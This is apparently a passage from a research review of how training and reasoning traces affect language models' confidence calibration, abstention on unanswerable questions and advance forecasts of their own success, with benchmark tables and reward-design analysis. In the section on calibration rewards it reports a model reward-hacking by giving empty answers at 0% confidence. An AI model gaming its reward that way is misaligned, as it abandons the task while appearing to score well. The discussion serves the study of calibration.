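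Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to settle on an answer too early. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding only the outcome made models more confident near the start of their reasoning, and that reasoning with this early confidence contained more flaws. Sometimes the model skipped the reasoning altogether.

Learning to reason by imitation does not reliably produce useful forecasts either. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct reasoning traces from a larger model and measured its confidence before it began to reason. Average AUROC over four maths benchmarks was 0.526, barely better than chance. This training was supervised, so the result doesn't show how reinforcement learning affects forecasts.

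### Unanswerable questions

Because correctness-only rewards encourage guessing, we would expect the training to reduce abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion, concern recent events or leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of maths and science problems by deleting the information before the question. A language model labelled each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human ones 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

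Model size had almost no effect on average recall among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. To compare training stages, Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3, a Llama 3.1-based family whose developers released a model after each stage. Instruction tuning and DPO raised recall for most kinds of unanswerable question. The main exception was questions with missing context, where recall dropped sharply during instruction tuning. Correctness-only reinforcement learning then lowered recall overall. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that the probability distribution for the first token of a response became more concentrated at every stage in the same family.

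The best-known figure from *AbstentionBench* is a 24% average fall in abstention after reasoning training. It comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Both were trained to imitate other models' reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning of their own, so the final stage of Tülu 3 is more direct evidence about correctness-only rewards, although it covers only one model family.

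Abstention is only indirect evidence about whether a model can predict its own success. Noticing that a question leaves out a needed fact, such as a dog's weight, is different from knowing whether one can solve a hard problem that has an answer. A model may also notice that the fact is missing and answer anyway. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, so part of the problem was their tendency to answer rather than abstain.

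Abstention can get worse while calibration improves. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, on factual questions. R1 declined to answer far less often and had modest accuracy on the additional questions it attempted. Yet on the questions both models attempted, R1's stated confidence had a lower ECE.

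Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that larger reasoning models abstained more often on unanswerable maths problems. They tested five models, telling them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The problems came from two datasets, SUM, which contains altered competition problems, and UMWP, which contains simpler word problems.

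| Model | Abstained on SUM | Abstained on UMWP |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 31% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 82% |

Within the two Qwen families, the larger model abstained 16 and 7 points more than the smaller one on SUM, but only about 2 points more on UMWP. Qwen3-8B abstained 30 points more than the equally large R1-Distill-Llama-8B on SUM, so differences in training or model family probably matter more than size over this range. The results may also disagree with *AbstentionBench* because Liu and colleagues used only maths problems and explicitly offered the option of abstaining, while the *AbstentionBench* comparison of sizes covered many subjects.

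*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions on answerable and unanswerable questions. The questions came from *AbstentionBench* and a set of school maths problems, some with a necessary number removed. The instruction-tuned models were generally better at abstaining when they should than at answering correctly, but the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. Part of this reversal could come from better answers, which reasoning training is meant to produce. But the reasoning models also abstained less accurately than the 83 people whose responses the researchers analyzed.

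The models often failed even when they had noticed the flaw in the question. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept going. When Liu and colleagues interrupted models that later failed to abstain, the models could often explain why the problem was unanswerable. By the end of the reasoning, probes of the models' internal activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy in most cases.

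## Thinking before stating confidence

Unlike ordinary chat models, reasoning models have had extra training and write a long reasoning trace before they answer. Training that rewards only correct answers tends to push stated confidence towards 100%, yet in LifeEval the reasoning models were far better calibrated than the chat models. Both results could hold if the training harms calibration and writing the trace improves it. Testing this requires experiments that change one and hold the other fixed.

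### Solving the task before forecasting it

A reasoning model asked to forecast its success can attempt the task in its trace before it answers. If a user asks a model how likely it is to solve an equation, the model may solve the equation, check the result and then output 97%, which is after-the-fact confidence rather than a forecast. Kale tells models not to solve the problem, but where a company keeps the trace private, outsiders can't check whether the model complied.

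Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models for a yes or no on whether they could solve each of 500 maths problems. For every pair of models, they correlated the difference in confidence with the difference in success. The median correlation was 0.129 when a reasoning model was paired with a non-reasoning model, and pairs of the same type showed no significant correlation. In many of the cases behind the positive result, the reasoning model had worked through the problem in its trace and based its yes or no on how that went.

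Moran and Whiting also treat the lack of correlation between pairs of reasoning models as a sign that these models compute instead of introspecting. This inference is weaker, because when two models have both tried a problem, each can still base its confidence on how its own attempt went, so their confidence should help predict which did better. The traces are better evidence, although the program that flagged them relied on rough signs such as numbered steps, mathematical notation and length.

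Researchers can avoid this problem in a few ways. Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off for their single-step coding tasks. Finlay and colleagues have the model write its forecast before its reasoning trace begins. Researchers can also choose tasks too long to finish in a trace, such as repairing a large program, which requires the model to run commands and read the output.

Models predict their own success less well before attempting a question than after answering it, and the gap seems to depend on the task. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models for their confidence before and after answering. Before answering, the two commercial models' confidence had an average AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on maths and 0.73 on logic. Confidence after answering was better in nearly every comparison,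 usually by a modest amount, with the largest gains on maths.

Kale also trained linear probes on the open models' activations from before they answered. The probes beat the models' stated forecasts by 0.11 in AUROC on factual questions but only 0.05 on maths. A model may already have most of what it needs to judge its chances on a factual question, whereas much of the relevant information on a maths problem appears only once it starts working.

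### Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the main experimental evidence that reasoning helps models state their confidence more accurately. The study compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (factual questions with one clear answer), and the maths and non-maths parts of two hard multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

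In a single response, the model reasoned its way to an answer, reasoned about its confidence in it, and chose one of ten labels from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). All the results therefore concern confidence assessed after the model had reached an answer. Three of the reasoning models rarely considered their confidence on their own, so the researchers added text to their reasoning traces to make them do so.

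Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC than its ordinary counterpart in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their detailed figures show a fourth exception on MMLU-Pro maths, where R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.105, against 0.094 for the ordinary model. In at least one version of the paper, two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures to three decimal places on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. Without those two, the reasoning model did better on all three measures in 20 of 24 comparisons. The table shows the remaining models on the two factual datasets.

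| Model | Correct (TriviaQA) | ECE | AUROC | Correct (NonambigQA) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning) | 73.8% | 0.052 | 0.795 | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
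| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, every reasoning model in the table had a lower ECE than its counterpart despite being less accurate, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. AUROC also rose in all eight comparisons, though by only 0.01 to 0.04 outside the GLM family. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the two highest confidence labels for more than 80% of the questions. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers over more labels but rarely went below 55%.

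The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge all concern AUROC on the multiple-choice exams. They found that ordinary models tended to choose the top confidence label when their answer was among the options, and the next one down when it was not and they had to pick the closest option. Failing to find one's answer among the options is a real sign of error, though Yoon and colleagues call it an unearned advantage. Open questions don't provide this sign.

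### The effect of the trace

Qwen3 can answer with its thinking mode on or off, so the two modes use the same parameters and differ only in the reasoning trace. In a follow-up test where models chose a verbal confidence label with no probability attached, thinking lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.778 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.710 on NonambigQA. Accuracy rose by less than 3 points on each dataset.

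Yoon and colleagues then cut off each reasoning trace at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length, and had the model give its answer and confidence from there. They used the two factual datasets because accuracy on them hardly depends on trace length. The reasoning models' calibration and discrimination improved steadily on almost every measure as more of the trace was included. The ordinary models did not improve consistently, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no reasoning. Even at 0%, the model gave its answer before its confidence, so none of these results shows how well it can predict its success before answering.

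To learn which parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning traces mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite them in two ways. One version removed phrases of doubt, such as "maybe" and "I think". The other removed alternatives and backtracking, and kept only what supported the final answer. In a third version, they cut the part where the model considered its own confidence.

| Trace given to R1-Distill-Qwen | ECE (TriviaQA) | AUROC | ECE (NonambigQA) | AUROC |
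|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking worsened ECE the most and also lowered AUROC. Removing the model's thoughts about its own confidence had little effect. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from considering the question, including answers the model later rejects, and little from introspection.

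Without phrases of doubt, the model became more overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Yoon and colleagues point out that it now gave almost only two confidence levels on TriviaQA, 95% for answers that were usually right and 65% for answers that were usually wrong. GPT-4.1 may also have influenced this result, because it could probably have answered many of the questions itself and might have turned "I think it's Denmark" into a flat statement more often when Denmark was correct.

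The last row bears on the effect of training. With no trace, R1-Distill-Qwen had worse ECE and AUROC on both sets than Qwen2.5-Instruct in its normal mode. Learning to reason had not improved its confidence estimates when it couldn't reason first. The comparison is a little unfair, because Qwen2.5-Instruct could write out its usual short reasoning, while cutting off a reasoning model's trace puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

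Ordinary models also gained from imitating the traces. Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning into the prompts of Qwen2.5-Instruct, GLM-4 and EXAONE-3.5. All three models improved on every measure of calibration and discrimination on both factual datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. However, the baseline was a two-turn prompt, which often gave worse confidence estimates than the single-turn prompt used in the main experiment. Compared with the single-turn prompt, Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA would be lower (0.696, down from 0.720), but the other five AUROC comparisons would still show a gain.

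On NonambigQA, the advantage of reasoning models over ordinary ones, measured by relative improvement in Brier score, grew with model size. Yoon and colleagues expect slow thinking to help more as models become more capable. The trend is encouraging, but it rests on one set of factual questions and a score that mixes calibration, discrimination and accuracy.

### Reasoning for longer

If confidence improves over a trace, a longer trace might improve it further. Yoon and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait" to the end of finished traces, which makes a model continue reasoning, but Brier scores did not reliably improve.

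In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini answer questions at low, medium and high reasoning and state their confidence in each answer. On the GPQA science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence must also have risen by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by more.

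Mei and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, although it improved both accuracy and calibration on average across their five datasets. Their main support is a set of questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Since accuracy on these is zero, ECE equals the model's average confidence, which rose with deeper reasoning by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. This shows that more reasoning can increase confidence in a wrong answer. But confidence in right answers may have risen more, which would improve discrimination, and they report no AUROC to check this. They also didn't test any non-reasoning models, so their finding that four reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers doesn't show whether reasoning made this better or worse.

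We would most expect extra reasoning to inflate confidence on factual questions, since a model can't derive a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on such questions. At its highest setting, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2%. Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6% on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smaller budget had cut them off before they finished. They gained nothing more at 2,048. With such small improvements in accuracy, any increase in confidence from the extra reasoning would be mostly unjustified.

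In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from United Nations climate reports and asked how confident the reports' scientists had been in each one. Longer reasoning did not improve the models' guesses and led them to overestimate the scientists' confidence. The models never rated their own answers, so the study does not directly test whether longer reasoning helps them predict their own success.

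*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, on 47 trick questions with four limits on reasoning length. It reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 at the longest limit and overconfidence above 0.25 at all four. These figures can't both be correct, because ECE can't be smaller than overconfidence.

### Confidence during long tasks

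For tasks that a model can't complete by reasoning alone, the best comparison of reasoning and ordinary models is the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues. It used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which are real bugs in open-source software. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, each running a command or some Python code. After every call, it estimated the probability that it would fix the bug with its remaining calls. When it submitted its work, it estimated the probability that the fix was correct. The model was told that the experiment tested its estimates, not its success on the tasks.

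The first estimate comes after one tool call, when almost all the work remains, so it is close to a forecast. The last estimate comes after the work is finished.

The study covered five OpenAI and five Claude configurations. Four had reasoning switched on: o1, GPT 5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with 4,096 reasoning tokens. All ten were overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse, on both overconfidence and AUROC.

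Estimates also improved little as the work progressed. Every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Final estimates had a significantly higher AUROC than first estimates in four of the ten configurations: GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 with reasoning off.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below where it had started. Early on, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve. It rose more slowly on tasks they would fail, but kept rising until the two groups were hard to tell apart by confidence. When several of these models reflected on their submitted work, their AUROC rose again substantially.

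In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar late improvement when models searched the web to answer hard questions. They tested five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and recorded stated confidence at every step. The average AUROC of that confidence was 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, and 0.85 at the end.

The models became less overconfident during this experiment, unlike the Sonnet models. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, although they succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%.

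Li and colleagues attribute the weak signal from early confidence to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, one of their three question sets, 87% of attempts included at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. A model's confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the outcome if the model soon abandons that line. Confidence was more informative after the last change of direction, but those steps are also closer to the end, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement comes from settling on a direction or from being nearly finished.

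A comparison with command-line tasks supports this account. The models changed direction less often in these tasks, where commands alter files and make it hard to start again. Halfway through, AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three of the models. GLM-4.7, one of the three, had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 midway through the web research.

### What could reconcile the results

Yoon and colleagues compared closely related models, while Barkan and colleagues mostly compared different products, where other differences could hide a benefit from reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT 5.1 took the software test both with reasoning off and at medium effort, and its final estimates were significantly more discriminating than its first ones only with reasoning off.

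The timing of the confidence estimate probably matters more. The gains in Yoon and colleagues' experiment appeared once the model had an answer to assess, and in the two experiments on long tasks, confidence was often most informative at the end of the task. But Barkan and colleagues' reasoning models had no advantage in their final estimates either.

Task length may explain that. A trace about a trivia question can cover the whole task, including the main alternative answers. In a software task, the trace before each command is mostly about what to do next, but success depends on how the finished program behaves in tests the model may not have run.

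A further possibility is that some traces test an answer while others only argue for it. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and it checks each one in a way that right answers pass 90% of the time and wrong ones 30%. By Bayes' rule, its confidence after a pass should be

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%

and after a failure it should be 18%. Average confidence stays at 60%, but right and wrong answers now differ, with an AUROC of 0.80. Now suppose the model writes a supporting argument that it could have written equally well for a wrong answer. This is no evidence at all, and confidence should stay at 60%. A model that treats it as a passed check will state 82% every time. It will be overconfident by 22 points and have an AUROC of 0.5.

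A trace that supplies evidence should raise confidence in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. Li and colleagues saw this at the end of web research, where final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in successful attempts and 6 points below it in failed ones. But in Mei and colleagues' study, confidence in wrong answers rose with more reasoning. The Sonnet models' confidence also rose during software tasks they failed, perhaps because completing another step looks like progress whether or not the fix will work. When Yoon and colleagues cut traces down to the parts that supported the answer, the traces no longer tested it, and ECE on TriviaQA nearly quadrupled.

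Larger models may be more prone to settling on an answer early and then arguing for it. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* measured how early Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters settled on an answer while reasoning about chemistry questions, and found that the larger models settled earlier. This seems to conflict with the larger gains that Yoon and colleagues found in larger models, but they tested finished reasoning models on factual questions, so the two results could both be right.

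A trace can also contain evidence that the model fails to use. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on the text that models wrote while judging whether they could do a task. It predicted success from features such as how often they used "maybe", "wait" or "stuck". They compared its predictions with how often the model answered yes over 20 repetitions. On maths problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o, against 0.63 for the model's own judgment. The classifier did better on three of the six benchmarks.

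Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model, which could revise the confidence but not the answer. Asking it neutrally to reconsider raised average ECE slightly. Asking it to find flaws lowered ECE on most of the hard question sets, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 benefited most. Some of that gain could come from lowering confidence in every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more confident when it reviewed its reasoning, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

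## Training with rewards for accurate confidence

Rewarding only correct answers tends to push a model's stated confidence towards 100%, so several groups have added a calibration reward, which is higher the closer the stated confidence is to the model's actual success.

### Why the reward needs two terms

Damani and colleagues have a model reason, answer, consider how the answer could be wrong, and then state its confidence q as a number from 0 to 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns

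reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest, at p², when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. It also still benefits from solving more problems. If its chance of success rises from 50% to 70%, the highest expected reward rises from 0.25 to 0.49.

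Without the correctness term, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p) at the best confidence. This is −0.21 at p = 0.7 and reaches its maximum of zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. A model could therefore get the maximum reward by giving a nonsense answer to every question and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a capable model this way, it began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) both fell to zero.

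Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but combining it with a correctness reward of 1 can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 50% chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive zero. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options and very little information. The model trained with log loss almost always gave an invalid answer, while the one trained with squared error guessed right 34% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. Log loss didn't cause this collapse on real factual questions, probably because the model had a good chance of success on more of them.

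### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs to consult. They removed necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of factual, common-sense, maths and science questions. All the confidence estimates in the table were made after the model had answered.

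| Training | Correct (HotpotQA) | ECE | AUROC | Correct (other sets) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and calibration rewards | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

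The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict from a question and its solution whether the answer is right. It did nearly as well as the calibration reward on HotpotQA, but its AUROC dropped on the other question sets. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence hardly changed. The calibration reward also beat the correctness reward in two other models. On the other question sets, AUROC was 0.65 with the calibration reward and 0.53 with the correctness reward for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.71 and 0.62 for Qwen3-8B.

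The average ECE of 0.21 on the other sets combines errors in opposite directions. The Qwen2.5 model was right 91% of the time on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.30, and 12% of the time on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.34. If it was consistently underconfident on CommonsenseQA and overconfident on SimpleQA, its mean confidence was about 61% on the first and 46% on the second. Its confidence would then have fallen by 15 points between the two sets while its accuracy fell by 79, which is the hard-easy effect again. The model could rank answers within each set but had not learned how much harder SimpleQA was than CommonsenseQA.

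Confidence trained on maths transferred less well. AUROC was 0.67 on maths and 0.60 on other subjects. It rose to 0.78 and 0.66 when the model was first trained on 500 examples of DeepSeek-R1 carefully expressing doubt, but accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

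Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues told the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

### Targets for forecasts and for finished answers

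An advance forecast concerns every attempt the model might make, so its natural target is the success rate over many attempts. A single outcome would also work in principle. If a model forecasts f and its true chance of success is p, the expected squared error against the success rate over N attempts is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)/N

This is lowest at f = p for any N, including 1, but the second term is noise. At p = 0.75, that term falls from 0.19 with one attempt to 0.006 with 32.

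When a model states its confidence after answering, the right target is 1 if the attempt was correct and 0 if it was not. A target of 75% for every attempt at a problem would teach the model to ignore evidence about the particular answer.

Finlay and colleagues train both estimates in one response with a method they call CALIBER. The model states a forecast f, reasons, answers, and states its confidence q in the answer. Apart from constants and a bonus for correct formatting, its reward is

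reward = y − (f − s)² − (q − y)²

where s is the success rate over 32 attempts at the same problem.

When the researchers used all these terms from the start, the forecasts collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered, because GRPO compares only attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time and forecasts 80% in some attempts and 70% in others. The lower forecast is better, but it earns only 0.10 more reward. When the model states 80% confidence after answering, a right answer earns 1.60 more than a wrong one, so whether an attempt happens to succeed affects the reward far more than a better forecast does. If every attempt forecasts 80%, the forecast term is the same for all of them and has no effect on training, however wrong the forecast is.

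Finlay and colleagues solved this with a warm-up that rewarded only the forecast and the format until the forecasts varied widely. The warm-up took 400 of the 500 training steps for their 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for their 30-billion-parameter model.

### Results for after-the-fact confidence

The same researchers trained models on maths problems to compare CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods. The table shows results on new problems of the same kind. The scores are for confidence stated after answering, except in the forecast-only row.

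| What the calibration reward trains | Correct (7B) | ECE | AUROC | Correct (30B) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correctness reward only) | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Confidence after answering, on the outcome | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Confidence after answering, on the success rate | 79.3% | 0.079 | 0.793 | 82.7% | 0.039 | 0.787 |
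| Forecast only, on the success rate | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.681 | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

At 30 billion parameters, the forecast-only method had almost the best ECE in the comparison, 0.023, but its AUROC of 0.508 was barely above chance. Its Brier score of 0.143 was slightly worse than the 0.142 it would have scored by always forecasting 82.8%, the model's own success rate, so the model had in effect learned only that rate. The 7-billion-parameter model learned somewhat more, with an AUROC of 0.681 and a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.159 for a constant forecast.

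Finlay and colleagues tested whether the choice of targets matters by swapping them, training the forecast on the single outcome and the after-the-fact confidence on the success rate. The next table compares the swapped version with CALIBER and with a reward like that of Damani and colleagues, on three sets of questions unlike the training problems.

| Test | Parameters | ECE, outcome reward only | ECE, CALIBER | ECE, swapped | AUROC, outcome reward only | AUROC, CALIBER | AUROC, swapped |
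|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 7 billion | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.601 | 0.585 | 0.600 |
| | 30 billion | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.143 | 0.618 | 0.731 | 0.725 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| | 30 billion | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.256 | 0.808 | 0.857 | 0.840 |
| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| | 30 billion | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.536 | 0.670 | 0.673 | 0.698 |

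Swapping the targets raised ECE in all six comparisons but changed AUROC by less than 0.03. On the maths problems, it raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 in the larger model and barely changed it in the smaller one.

The small effect on AUROC is surprising if training on the success rate teaches a model to ignore its own mistakes. But these AUROCs mostly compare answers to different questions, so a test of repeated attempts at the same question would show the difference between the targets more clearly. The training schedules also differed for the larger model, which had 100 steps of warm-up with CALIBER and 400 steps of preliminary training in the swapped version, so some of its higher ECE may come from the schedule.

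Both models answered only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and their confidence was still far too high after every kind of training.

### The quality of CALIBER's advance forecasts

CALIBER's main results cover only the estimate the model makes after answering. Finlay and colleagues don't report ECE or AUROC for the forecasts, but their appendix gives the mean forecast separately for successful and failed attempts. Weighting these two means by the success and failure rates gives the overall mean forecast.

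| Test | Parameters | Mean forecast when right | Mean forecast when wrong | Overall mean forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7 billion | 78.5% | 62.6% | 75% | 78.0% |
| | 30 billion | 93.6% | 91.2% | 93% | 81.7% |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 64.1% | 51.4% | 59% | 63.0% |
| | 30 billion | 89.9% | 88.5% | 89% | 57.0% |
| GPQA | 7 billion | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52% | 38.2% |
| | 30 billion | 89.0% | 88.8% | 89% | 58.0% |
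| SimpleQA | 7 billion | 42.9% | 37.2% | 37% | 5.0% |
| | 30 billion | 87.8% | 87.6% | 88% | 4.9% |

The larger model forecast about a 90% chance of success on every test, including SimpleQA, where it almost always failed. The smaller model's forecasts fell as the tests got harder, though not enough to match its actual success rate. On maths and trivia, its forecasts were clearly higher for questions it got right than for those it got wrong. The smaller model's forecasts would have been much more informative to a user deciding whether to let a model try a question.

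Finlay and colleagues suggest that learning to forecast may explain why CALIBER's final confidence carries over to new subjects. The larger model's results count against this, because its forecasts contained almost no information, yet its final confidence was well calibrated on GPQA, averaging 59% compared with a success rate of 58%.

The difference between the models may not be due to size. The larger one also had a different architecture and a much shorter warm-up, followed by 400 steps in which the other rewards could outweigh the forecast reward. Its forecasts varied widely when the warm-up ended, so they may have collapsed later.

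### Separate updates for reasoning and confidence

When correctness and confidence are combined into a single reward, an inaccurate confidence statement reduces the credit for good reasoning. A right answer stated with 10% confidence earns 0.19, so GRPO may discourage the whole response, including the steps that solved the problem. Ma and colleagues argue that this is why calibration rewards can reduce accuracy. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the confidence tokens.

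After training on maths with the combined reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 56.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.139 across five test sets. With DCPO, it averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. Removing the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258. DCPO's confidence was also better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.914 on AIME 2024 problems, against 0.823 for the combined reward.

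The loss of accuracy that DCPO avoids is hard to measure. The model trained only for correctness scored 60.4% when it just had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, as the other two models did. The combined reward lowered accuracy by either 4 points or 1, depending on which score is the fair comparison. The 60.4% score may be fairer, because the correctness-only model had never practiced stating its confidence. In experiments by Damani and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues, adding a reward for accurate after-the-fact confidence in the outcome lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on the kind of questions used in training.

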